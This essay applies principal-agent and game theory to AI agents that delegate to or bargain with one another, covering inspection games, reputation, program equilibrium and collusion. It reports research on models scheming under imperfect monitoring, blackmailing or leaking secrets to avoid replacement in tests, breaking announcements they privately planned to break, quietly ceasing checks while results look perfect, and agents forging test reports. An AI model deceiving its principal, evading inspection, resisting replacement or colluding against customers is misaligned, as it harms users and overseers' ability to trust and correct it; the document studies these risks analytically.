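Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text. According to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), charging by the token gives a delegate reason to pad its answers, overthink easy problems and secretly switch to a cheaper model. Paying for results would remove the reward for padding, but only if the delegator can measure the results it cares about. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts,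 and concludes that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives. A testing agent that earns a bonus for each fault it reports might report a hundred trivial ones.

### The inspection game

A delegator that can't write a good contract around results can pay a fixed fee and sometimes check. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, describe the standard model. The delegate chooses whether to work or shirk, and at the same time the delegator chooses whether to inspect. Working costs the delegate *g* and produces something worth *v* to the delegator, while shirking costs and produces nothing. An inspection costs the delegator *h* and always reveals shirking. The delegator pays a fee *w* unless it has inspected and found shirking. In each cell, the delegator's payoff comes first:

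| | Delegate works | Delegate shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator inspects | *v* − *w* − *h*, *w* − *g* | −*h*, 0 |
| Delegator doesn't inspect | *v* − *w*, *w* − *g* | −*w*, *w* |

No fixed pair of choices by the delegator and the delegate is stable. Suppose *w* is 10, *g* is 2 and *h* is 1. If the delegator never inspects, the delegate shirks and keeps 10 instead of 8. If the delegate always shirks, the delegator inspects, because an inspection that costs 1 saves a fee of 10. If the delegator always inspects, the delegate works, but then inspections find nothing and the delegator does better to stop.

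The stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a pair of probabilities. Let *i* be the probability that the delegator inspects and *s* the probability that the delegate shirks. Working earns the delegate *w* − *g* for certain. Shirking earns it *w* only when nobody inspects, or (1 − *i*) × *w* on average. The delegate is indifferent when these are equal:

*w* − *g* = (1 − *i*) × *w*, which gives *i* = *g*/*w*.

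An inspection costs the delegator *h* and saves it the fee whenever the delegate has shirked. The delegator is indifferent when

*s* × *w* = *h*, which gives *s* = *h*/*w*.

With the numbers above, the delegator inspects 20% of jobs and the delegate shirks on 10% of them. If either rate were higher or lower, one of the parties would gain by changing its behaviour. Neither party has to choose at random. For example, a delegator that hires many testing agents faces the same 10% chance of shirking if one in ten of them shirks and it can't tell which.

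The arrangement is wasteful. If finished work is worth 20, the delegator earns 8 per job on average, but would earn 10 if the delegate always worked and nobody inspected. The delegate earns 8 in both cases, so the delegator bears the whole loss.

### Why a good record no longer settles the matter

Under the checking rule for a delegate of fixed reliability, if a failure loses 10 and a check costs 1, the delegator should check when the chance of failure is above 10%. The inspection game uses the same amounts, with the delegator losing a fee of 10 if it doesn't inspect a delegate that shirks, and paying 1 for each inspection. The delegate shirks on exactly 10% of jobs, because the delegator would stop inspecting if the rate were any lower and would inspect every job if it were any higher.

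If a delegate has a fixed failure rate of 5%, the delegator can stop checking and save money. But if the delegator stops checking a strategic delegate because it has shirked on only 5% of jobs so far, the delegate loses its only reason to work. It then shirks every time, and the delegator loses 10 per job. The 5% record accurately showed how the delegate behaves when it expects inspections. The models in Chen's escape room could safely check less because their teammate followed a script. With a strategic delegate and these payoffs, the delegator needs to inspect at least 20% of jobs, however good the delegate's record is.

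A delegator may not know whether its agent always does the work or does it only when the agent benefits. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an inspector facing a firm that either always complies or complies only when it benefits, and that can influence the inspector's beliefs through its conduct. Suppose half of all testing agents always work and the other half are strategic, shirking on one job in ten. A strategic agent has a 35% chance of passing ten inspected jobs, so ten passes raise the probability that an agent always works from 50% to 74%. If strategic agents instead work perfectly until a large job comes along, passing ten small jobs leaves the probability at 50%.

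### What reduces shirking and what only changes inspection

How often each party inspects or shirks depends on the other party's payoffs. If the delegate stands to gain more from shirking, the delegator has to inspect more often to keep the delegate indifferent between working and shirking, but the shirking rate doesn't change. The shirking rate changes only if the delegator's gain from inspecting changes.

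| Change to the example | Delegator inspects | Delegate shirks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Work costs the delegate 4 instead of 2 | 40% | 10% |
| An inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| A shirker who is caught pays a fine of 10 to a third party | 10% | 10% |
| A shirker who is caught pays the delegator a fine of 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Catching a shirker also prevents damage of 90 | 20% | 1% |
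| The delegator pays a bonus of 2 when it inspects and finds work done | 17% | 25% |
| The fee rises to 20 | 10% | 5% |

A fine that goes to a third party leaves shirking at 10% because the delegator responds by inspecting half as often. A bonus increases shirking, since it raises the delegator's cost of inspecting an honest delegate. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports the same prediction from standard theory, that fines deter shirking and bonuses encourage it. A higher fee reduces both shirking and inspection, but in the example it costs the delegator 10 more per job, far more than it saves. Cheaper inspection is more attractive because it doesn't require paying the delegate more.

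Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of AI training, where a "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often but does not change how often the solver behaves well. That depends on the auditor's rewards for catching errors, its costs of checking and its penalty for false alarms.

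People don't settle at exactly these rates. Nosenzo and colleagues had volunteers play a version in which theory predicts that employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only 46%. In other versions, the employer could pay to punish or reward the employee after an inspection, and either power reduced shirking to 29%. When employers could give rewards without inspecting first, shirking fell to 15%. These rewards were at the employer's discretion and the pairs played repeatedly, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction about promised bonuses. The drop may depend on people's readiness to return a favour, which a testing agent may lack.

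The delegator can also avoid the equilibrium by committing to an inspection schedule in advance. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, shows that if an inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the other party complies for as long as inspections remain. In the example, a delegator committed to inspecting slightly more than 20% of jobs gets honest work every time and earns about 9.8 per job instead of 8. It must keep inspecting even though it never finds anything, which is hard for a manager with a budget to defend. A software delegator could have the inspection rate fixed in its code, but this works only if the delegate knows the rate and cannot predict which jobs the delegator will inspect.

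### When the same parties meet again

Repetition can make honesty worthwhile without inspections, provided the delegator eventually learns what happened. In a repeated trust game, for example, the sender passes on 10 each round, and the receiver gets 30 and returns 15. If the receiver ever keeps all 30, the sender never trusts it again.

If the receiver keeps everything, it gains an extra 15 now but loses 15 in every later round. Let *δ* be the value it places on the next round relative to the present one, so that 15 is worth 15 × *δ* today if it comes in the next round and 15 × *δ*² if it comes in the round after that. The losses in all later rounds add up to 15 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is at least 15 when *δ* is at least one half. A receiver that values the next round at least half as much as this one therefore stays honest.

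*δ* combines the receiver's patience with the chance of another round. A receiver that discounts the future by 10% per round and has a 50% chance of another round has a *δ* of 0.45 and keeps the money. If the sender forgives the receiver after refusing to trust it for only two rounds, the required *δ* rises to at least 0.62.

Several features of AI agents weaken this mechanism:

- **A known last round.** If both parties know that the tenth job is the last, the receiver has nothing to lose by keeping the money then. The sender expects this and sends nothing. The ninth job then has no future to protect either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. A contract for a fixed number of pages has this structure.
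- **Copies.** A company may run a thousand copies of a coding agent, each of which does one job. No copy faces a next round of its own. The threat works only if the customer treats all the copies as one party and the company makes each copy behave as if it will share the consequences.
- **Resets.** A delegator that starts each job with an empty memory will trust a delegate that cheated it yesterday. If the delegate's memory is empty, it won't know that it has a reputation to protect unless its instructions mention it.
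- **Replaceable identities.** If a new account costs less than 15 and newcomers receive the same trust as everyone else, a receiver that keeps 30 every round and comes back under a new name earns more than an honest one.

A record shared among many delegators would make cheating more expensive, though only if the record follows whoever is behind the account.

Repetition helps less in the inspection game. The delegate earns 8 per round in the equilibrium with inspections, the same as when it works and nobody inspects, so going back to inspections after it shirks doesn't punish it. Nosenzo and colleagues find that the players therefore can't sustain a pattern where the delegator never inspects and the delegate always works. They can come close if the delegator periodically tolerates shirking.

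Dismissal is a stronger threat. A delegate that shirks gains 2 now and loses 8 in every later round, so it stays honest if it values the next round at least a fifth as much as this one. But the threat only works if the delegator can find out about the shirking. In the experiment, employers could see from their earnings whether the employee had worked. A shop owner may never learn that their page was barely tested if it happens to work.

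### The claim that scheming is rational

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that developers should apply this theory to any system in which one AI agent assigns tasks to others. Their argument, published in January, proceeds as follows:

1. Delegates receive information that the delegator doesn't automatically share, because each has its own instructions, tools and reasoning.
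2. To see everything, the delegator would have to read every delegate's tool calls, documents and reasoning, which is too expensive.
3. Therefore delegates hold information relevant to the task that the delegator lacks.
4. A delegate may also have an objective that diverges from the delegator's, and may be aware of when and how others oversee it.
5. Under these conditions, scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring.

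Rauba and colleagues use "scheming" to mean deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping information relevant to the task to advance an aim that conflicts with the principal's.

The first three steps are convincing. A language-model orchestrator can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and ten delegates can easily produce more than that. Rauba and colleagues argue against having it read their work piece by piece, because models tend to lose information in long texts and an orchestrator that had to follow everything would have little reason to delegate. Still, a delegator doesn't always need to see everything. It can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the delegate found it, and Holmström's result means that even a partial log is useful.

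Step 4 depends on evidence of misaligned goals in language models. Rauba and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The tests built that conflict into the scenario, so they show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often a hired coding agent would have aims that conflict with its customer's.

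Step 5 is too strong. In the inspection game, a delegator that inspects 25% of jobs monitors very imperfectly, yet a delegate that only maximises its earnings works every time, because shirking would earn it 7.5 instead of 8. Under imperfect monitoring, scheming is rational only if the gain from it exceeds the expected loss from being caught. Rauba and colleagues come close to this condition when they write that the private benefit of scheming "might exceed" that of transparency. With the condition added, the claim is sound but weaker, and to apply it the delegator must estimate the gain, the loss and the chance of detection.

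Rauba and colleagues also sort scheming into two classic problems, hidden action and hidden information. A delegate that is already working against its principal and conceals this is a case of hidden action. One that behaves well now to gain trust and autonomy for later is a case of hidden information, because it misleads others about what kind of agent it is. Rauba and colleagues consider the AI safety terms for these, "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", unnecessary. The classification helps in choosing a remedy. Inspections and pay for results address hidden action, while hidden information calls for tests that distinguish real alignment from the appearance of it. But economists separate the two by whether the problem arises before or after the parties sign a contract, and Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. They suggest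 treating the model's public release as the moment of signing.

### Whether language models respond to pay

All of this assumes a delegate that adjusts its behaviour to get what it wants. A language model may have no stable aims, and withholding its pay may not affect what it does. Rauba and colleagues reply that economists also treat people as rational for convenience, and that the assumption suits language models better because developers explicitly train them to optimise an objective. But training a model to score well on coding problems doesn't make it care about a fee when it later writes a booking page.

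*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy. The promise was only words, however, the models had little to gain by trying less, and on addition they were already right every time. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model would choose a lower-effort course of action when its instructions reward one.

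Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested that choice. A model can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task. Scripted partners ensure that uncovering the danger leads to a success worth 1 to the pair, of which the model receives a fixed share. If the fee is 0.10, helping pays the model only when its share exceeds 45%, although the pair as a whole gains in any case. Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. Three of the five models he compared in this way changed their behaviour close to the point where helping began to pay:

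| Model | Helps when it would lose 0.05 | Helps when it would break even | Helps when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved here much like the self-interested delegate in the theory. Claude Opus 4.8 fits this description less well than the table suggests. It helped in 46.3% of all decisions where helping would have lost it money, so it must have helped more often when the loss was large than when it was 0.05. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of its losing decisions. Both models correctly answered every question about which choice paid more, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the other agent.

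Fable 5 was not reliably generous, though. In another version of the game, without scripted partners, it chose to uncover the danger in 55.6% of cases when doing so was free, 5.6% when the fee was 0.15 and none when it was 0.40. This supports the objection that models lack stable aims, since a delegator who had watched Fable 5 in only one version would have predicted the other badly. It doesn't support the claim that models ignore costs, since Fable 5 uncovered the danger less often as the fee rose.

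Rewards can also shape a model during training, before anyone delegates to it. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" only if the training signal makes it more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve programming problems while an auditor checked its code and another program kept adjusting the rewards for both. The best version produced 52% fewer hallucinations (confident wrong answers) than their strongest comparison methods. A penalty during training can therefore change a model's behaviour even if threatening one in a prompt would not.

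Malenfant found that rewarding results can eliminate the effort a delegator wanted. He used a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With Muse Spark 1.1, the pair's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which the model paid to look for the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option that looked most valuable in the game was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. A delegator that looked only at results in the original game would have seen a perfect record and not known that the model had almost stopped checking.

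The party that responds to pay may also be the company that provides the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising its user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. As preliminary evidence, it cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose model now decides how long to think and whose default effort setting is in the middle of the range. Such a setting can save money even if the model has no interests of its own. The setting also doesn't prove that the company is shirking, because customers may prefer faster answers.

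This means a delegator's penalty has to affect the company that runs the agent. If the shop owner refuses to pay for an inadequate test, the testing agent may write its next report the same way, but its company will notice the missing fee and can change the number of browsers the agent tries. That may take weeks, so the delegator should keep inspecting the agent's work in the meantime.

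## Agents that act for rival principals

When a company's agent deals with a rival's agent, the company must consider how the rival will react to the agent it sends. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* calls settings like this, where machines acting for different principals interact, "delegation games". In these games, a principal can gain by sending an agent whose aims differ from its own.

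In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how a principal can gain by delegating to an agent whose authority or incentives differ from its own. For example, a buyer who would pay up to 100 can send an agent with authority to pay only 80. A seller who knows the agent's limit has to choose between 80 and no sale. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to competing firms, whose owners can gain by hiring managers who care about more than profit.

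### Gaining from an aggressive delegate

Suppose firms A and B rent out identical computing capacity, and each lets an AI agent decide how much to offer. The margin, or price minus unit cost, is 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total on offer. If A offers *a* and B offers *b*, A earns *a* × (12 − *a* − *b*), which is highest when *a* = (12 − *b*)/2. The same rule holds for B. If each agent maximises its own firm's profit, each offers 4, the margin is 4, and each firm earns 16.

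Now A tells its agent to add a bonus of 3 to the profit for every unit it rents out. The agent then offers *a* = (15 − *b*)/2. B's agent knows this and still maximises profit, so A's agent ends up offering 6 units and B's offers 3. The margin falls to 3, and A earns 18 while B earns 9.

A's gain comes entirely from B's retreat. If B's agent had kept offering 4, A's agent would have offered 5.5 and earned only 13.75.

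B can do the same. If A's bonus is *s* and B's is *t*, A's agent offers (12 + 2*s* − *t*)/3 and the margin is (12 − *s* − *t*)/3. A's profit is the offer multiplied by the margin, which is highest when *s* = (12 − *t*)/4. When both firms follow this rule, each sets a bonus of 2.4, each agent offers 4.8, and each firm earns 11.52. Neither firm gains by dropping its bonus alone, because its profit would fall to 10.24.

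| | Total on offer | A earns | B earns | Customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents maximise profit | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Only A's agent is aggressive | 9 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 |
| Both agents are aggressive | 9.6 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 |

The last column is the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Customers gain more from the contest between the firms' agents than the firms lose.

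The best bias to give an agent depends on how the rival reacts. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price and sell somewhat different products, their owners do better with managers who are less eager for sales. A manager who keeps the price high encourages the rival to raise its own, so customers pay more.

### What the rival has to see

B's agent offers less because it knows what A's agent will do. Suppose A can secretly change its agent's instructions. If B's agent offers 3 because it expects 6 from A, A's most profitable offer is 4.5, which would earn 20.25 instead of 18. A would therefore announce an aggressive agent and secretly run an ordinary one. B's agent can work this out, so it ignores the announcement, and both firms go back to offering 4 and earning 16. Michael Katz analysed this problem in 1991. In simple cases like this one, a contract that the rival can't observe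 has no effect on how the rival plays. Secrecy helps both firms here, since each earns 16 instead of 11.52.

A could show B its agent's prompt, but B would also need proof that the agent runs on that prompt and that A can't replace it before the agent makes its offer. Even a genuine prompt only partly determines what a language model does.

B can predict what A's agent will do from its code more easily if the code is simple. If the agent calculates its offer from a formula, B can run the same program and see the offer. If the program passes the decision to a language model, B can read every line and still not know what the model will decide.

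Knowing which model a rival agent uses is limited evidence of whether it will keep its word. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its public announcements in one game and 62% in another. Agents may also draw the wrong conclusions from what they learn about one another. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) reports experiments in which agents received a score for how similarly they and their partner tend to decide. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from meaningful tests or random controls. A rival could exploit such an agent by faking a high score.

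### Programs that read each other

Transparency caused the firms' joint loss, but it can also prevent such losses. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced **program equilibrium** in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's before it acts, and in equilibrium neither can gain by submitting a different one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how delegating to programs that can compare their instructions makes cooperation possible. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. When the players choose for themselves, both defect, because defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does. If each instead submits a program with the instruction "cooperate if the other instruction is identical to this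 one, and otherwise defect", both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different instruction while the other keeps this one gets at most 2, because the other's program defects.

The two firms could each submit a program that offers 4 if the rival's program is identical and 6 if it isn't. Each would earn 16, and a firm that submitted a different program would earn at most 9.

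The program each player reads has to be the one that runs, and its owner must not be able to override it. Comparing texts is also fragile, since two programs that differ only by a comma would fail to cooperate, though more sophisticated programs can avoid this.

Even with better programs, the players still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that results about commitments of this kind typically show that almost any division can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may make the commitment before either learns of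 the other's.

### Making a clash harmless

The two firms can predict what happens if they don't agree, so both know that 16 is better than 11.52. When nobody can predict this, it is harder to find an agreement that both sides consider an improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is two countries that want the same desert. Each appoints a representative, who either demands the desert or yields it. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither demands it, each gets 1.

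The countries could toss a coin for the desert, and each would get 1 on average. But a country that expects the other to back down would refuse the toss, because it expects to get 2 without it.

Each country could also send its leader to make the demand without an army. No representative would normally choose this, because an unarmed country loses heavily to an armed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries tell their representatives to do without an army and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3. The representatives then face the same figures as before and have no reason to play differently. The countries' real payoffs, however, change:

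| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

This is a **safe Pareto improvement**. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and a safe one does so whatever the representatives would have done. The countries therefore needn't agree on who would have won or what division is fair.

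The argument assumes two things about the representatives. They ignore any option that is worse than another in every case, and play the same way whether or not it is available. They also play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

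Language models may not always choose their best action or respond only to a game's payoffs. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw GPT-4o recognise that one action was best in every case and still choose at random to remain unpredictable. They also suspect that models do better in the prisoner's dilemma than in other games partly because it is so common in their training data. If so, a model may play differently when the same payoffs come with an unfamiliar story.

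Each country must also verify how the other's representative values a clash. A representative who knew that a clash was really worth 1 would always demand, because demanding would then yield 1 more whatever the other did. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that principals who expect clashes to do little harm may choose more aggressive agents. It adds that the parties may insist on different safe improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem, and that hasty commitments may prevent them from agreeing on one later. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

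Later work requires less of the parties. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games (2024)* uses programs that renegotiate when their original plans would lead to a wasteful clash, replacing that result with one better for both sides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept (2025)* studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which might suit agents whose prompts are secret but whose actions are logged.

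Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the agents play with symbolic moves, which the principals have promised to turn into real actions and payments. In one of their examples, each side loses 9 if they clash, and if one side gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. With the promised payments, each side loses only 2 in a clash, and a side that gives way gets 3 while the other still gets 5. The principals in this version must be able to enforce payments as well as actions.

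### Announcements that agents don't keep

Most agents today can't prove what their instructions are, but they can easily announce what they intend to do. Shi and colleagues tested whether language models do what they announce. They put five agents in a group and told each to maximise its own outcome. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then took turns announcing their intended actions, which carried no penalty and didn't bind them. Finally, each agent chose an action in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings went into the next round's prompt.

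Shi and colleagues ran six games with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 ten-round trials per condition. The table shows how often agents acted against their own announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a bill, which rewards expensive orders | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| A bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
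| A lake yields nothing if the group overfishes | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| One player must volunteer or the others lose | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Players pay into a pool that all share | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

When an agent broke its announcement, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. The share of broken announcements planned this way was above 90% in several of the games with the most broken announcements, and above half in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game that had any. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game was a clear exception at 4.5%, so it mostly changed its decision after hearing the other agents. These figures rely on the models' written plans, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

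Agents that broke their announcements didn't always hurt anyone. In the diners' game, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner nets 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner nets 6.8 and the others net 1.8 each. GPT-5.2 agents typically announced cheap orders but ordered expensive dishes, and earned 2.00, while Llama agents typically announced expensive orders but ordered cheap dishes, and earned 2.99.

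Honesty didn't guarantee cooperation either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, about nine in ten announced cheap orders in the first round, but all of them placed expensive ones. By the fourth round they truthfully announced expensive orders. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, while their earnings stayed at 2.00. The ratings reflected how well the agents could predict one another, not whether they benefited.

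### Who profits in mixed groups

In the diners' game, a single Llama agent earned far less than a majority running on another model. It earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, while they earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, while they earned 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. By contrast, a single Claude agent earned 5.99 among four Llama agents, while they earned 1.95.

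Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and the other two models treating them as cheap talk. Their data fit this explanation poorly. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced expensive orders but nearly all ordered cheaply, so they were not following one another's announcements. When one Llama agent sat among four Claude agents, Llama's orders matched a Claude announcement 55% of the time, and the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. A simpler explanation is that Llama orders the cheap dish more often, whatever the others say. Neither explanation accounts for why two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 1.53.

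An agent can earn more than the others without exploiting them. In the bar game, one Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 a round, while the Llama agents earned 0.04. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, so the Claude agent usually had the bar to itself and took nothing from them.

For a principal, a rival agent's announcement is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do, and an agent's results against copies of itself don't predict its results against others. The experiment covered only three models, which their developers have since replaced, and all the agents had the same simple instruction.

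### Rules that help selfish agents cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues tested how selfish agents behave when the rules give them a reason to cooperate. Their CoopEval benchmark uses four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. Six models played each other under several sets of rules, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. As in Shi and colleagues' experiment, each agent was told to maximise its own points.

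Two of the four sets of rules rely on memory. Under repetition, the same agents have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, agents keep changing partners but see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The other two rely on commitment. Under mediation, each agent may delegate its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. This is close to a program equilibrium, except that a trusted third party runs the program. Under contracting, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions.

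In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract that transfers 2 from a lone defector to the cooperator would leave the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player would do better by cooperating whatever the other did. In the experiment, the agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

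Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Rules | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | Not measured |
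| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. As users switched to better-earning models, GPT-4o disappeared and the average fell further. With a mechanism, switching removed the models that handled the rules badly. For example, GPT-4o scored only 0.243 under mediation in the mixed population because it often failed to hand over its decision to the mediator. The final scores are calculated from the recorded match-ups, so they show which existing models would survive, but not how a developer might redesign a model to beat the mechanism.

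In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection also remains stable. The theory doesn't explain the weak results for reputation. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and they cooperated more when further rounds were less likely. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for a model to understand than a history it has to interpret. He also cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism, so better-designed reputation rules might do well.

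Agents can split the gains unequally even when the average score is high. Under contracting, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138 in the mixed population, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. A principal whose agent negotiates badly may gain little from a successful mechanism. In CoopEval, mediators always follow their published plans and contract payments always arrive, so companies that want these results from real agents need someone to enforce both.

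### When cooperation becomes collusion

The two computing firms could use the same tools to form a cartel. If their matching programs offered 3 units each instead of 4, the margin would rise to 6 and each firm would earn 18 instead of 16. Together the firms would earn 4 more, while the customers' gain would fall from 32 to 18. Even the more modest agreement to give up aggressive agents would earn the firms 8.96 more in total and cost the customers 14.08.

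By contrast, avoiding a war over the desert harms nobody outside the agreement, at least in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model. Both agreements serve the principals, and the same kind of commitment can support either, so an observer has to ask who else is affected to tell them apart. CoopEval's scores count only what the players earn, so they don't measure effects on outsiders, and a perfect cartel would score 1. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the danger and recommend caution in using their results.

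The outsider may even be one of the agents' own customers. The coding company from the booking example could sign a contract to pay the testing company for each clean report. Both companies would gain, but the shop owner would receive more untested pages.

A platform that lets rivals' agents verify each other's instructions therefore helps them avoid damaging conflict, but it also gives members of a cartel proof that nobody is cheating. The platform could reduce the risk of collusion by letting agents make binding commitments about how to settle disputes, but not about prices or quantities.

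## Manipulation of the agent that delegates

A rival's agent can gain by bargaining hard or committing itself in advance, which changes the delegator's options without affecting its judgement. It can also gain by interfering with that judgement. For example, if the coding company wants the shop owner's agent to accept a page without checking it, the company can lower its price, which gives the agent a real reason to take more risk. It can also attach a forged test report, which gives the agent false evidence that the page works.

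### Error, bargaining, persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is deliberate, unlike an honest mistake, although both can produce the same false report. Hard bargaining is also deliberate, but it is open. A coding agent that refuses to work for less than 80 is stating its terms, and becomes manipulative only if it invents a second customer who has offered 90. Ordinary persuasion also tries to change the delegator's mind, but it uses relevant reasons that the delegator can assess for itself.

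A useful test for manipulation is whether an agent's principal would want it to be influenced by what influenced it. The shop owner would want her agent to respond to a lower price or a sound argument, but not to a fake certificate.

Results alone are often not enough to distinguish manipulation from error. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that debate among agents consistently raised the group's accuracy on logic problems. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate can lower accuracy, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because models often give up a correct answer to agree with a peer's faulty reasoning. No agent in those groups was trying to mislead the others. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) adds an agent that argues for a wrong answer, and tracks both the group's accuracy and how often the others agree with that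 agent. A fall in accuracy alone could be ordinary confusion, but if agreement with the adversary also rises, the adversary is the likely cause.

Replying quickly to an agent can be a borderline case of manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents buy meals and building work for customers from agents that represent businesses. The assistants accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. A restaurant that knows this can win orders by answering first, without saying anything false. If the customer is in a hurry, a fast reply is useful to her and the restaurant is competing fairly. If she would rather have her agent compare offers, the restaurant is profiting from a habit of her agent's that she wouldn't want, which is close to manipulation.

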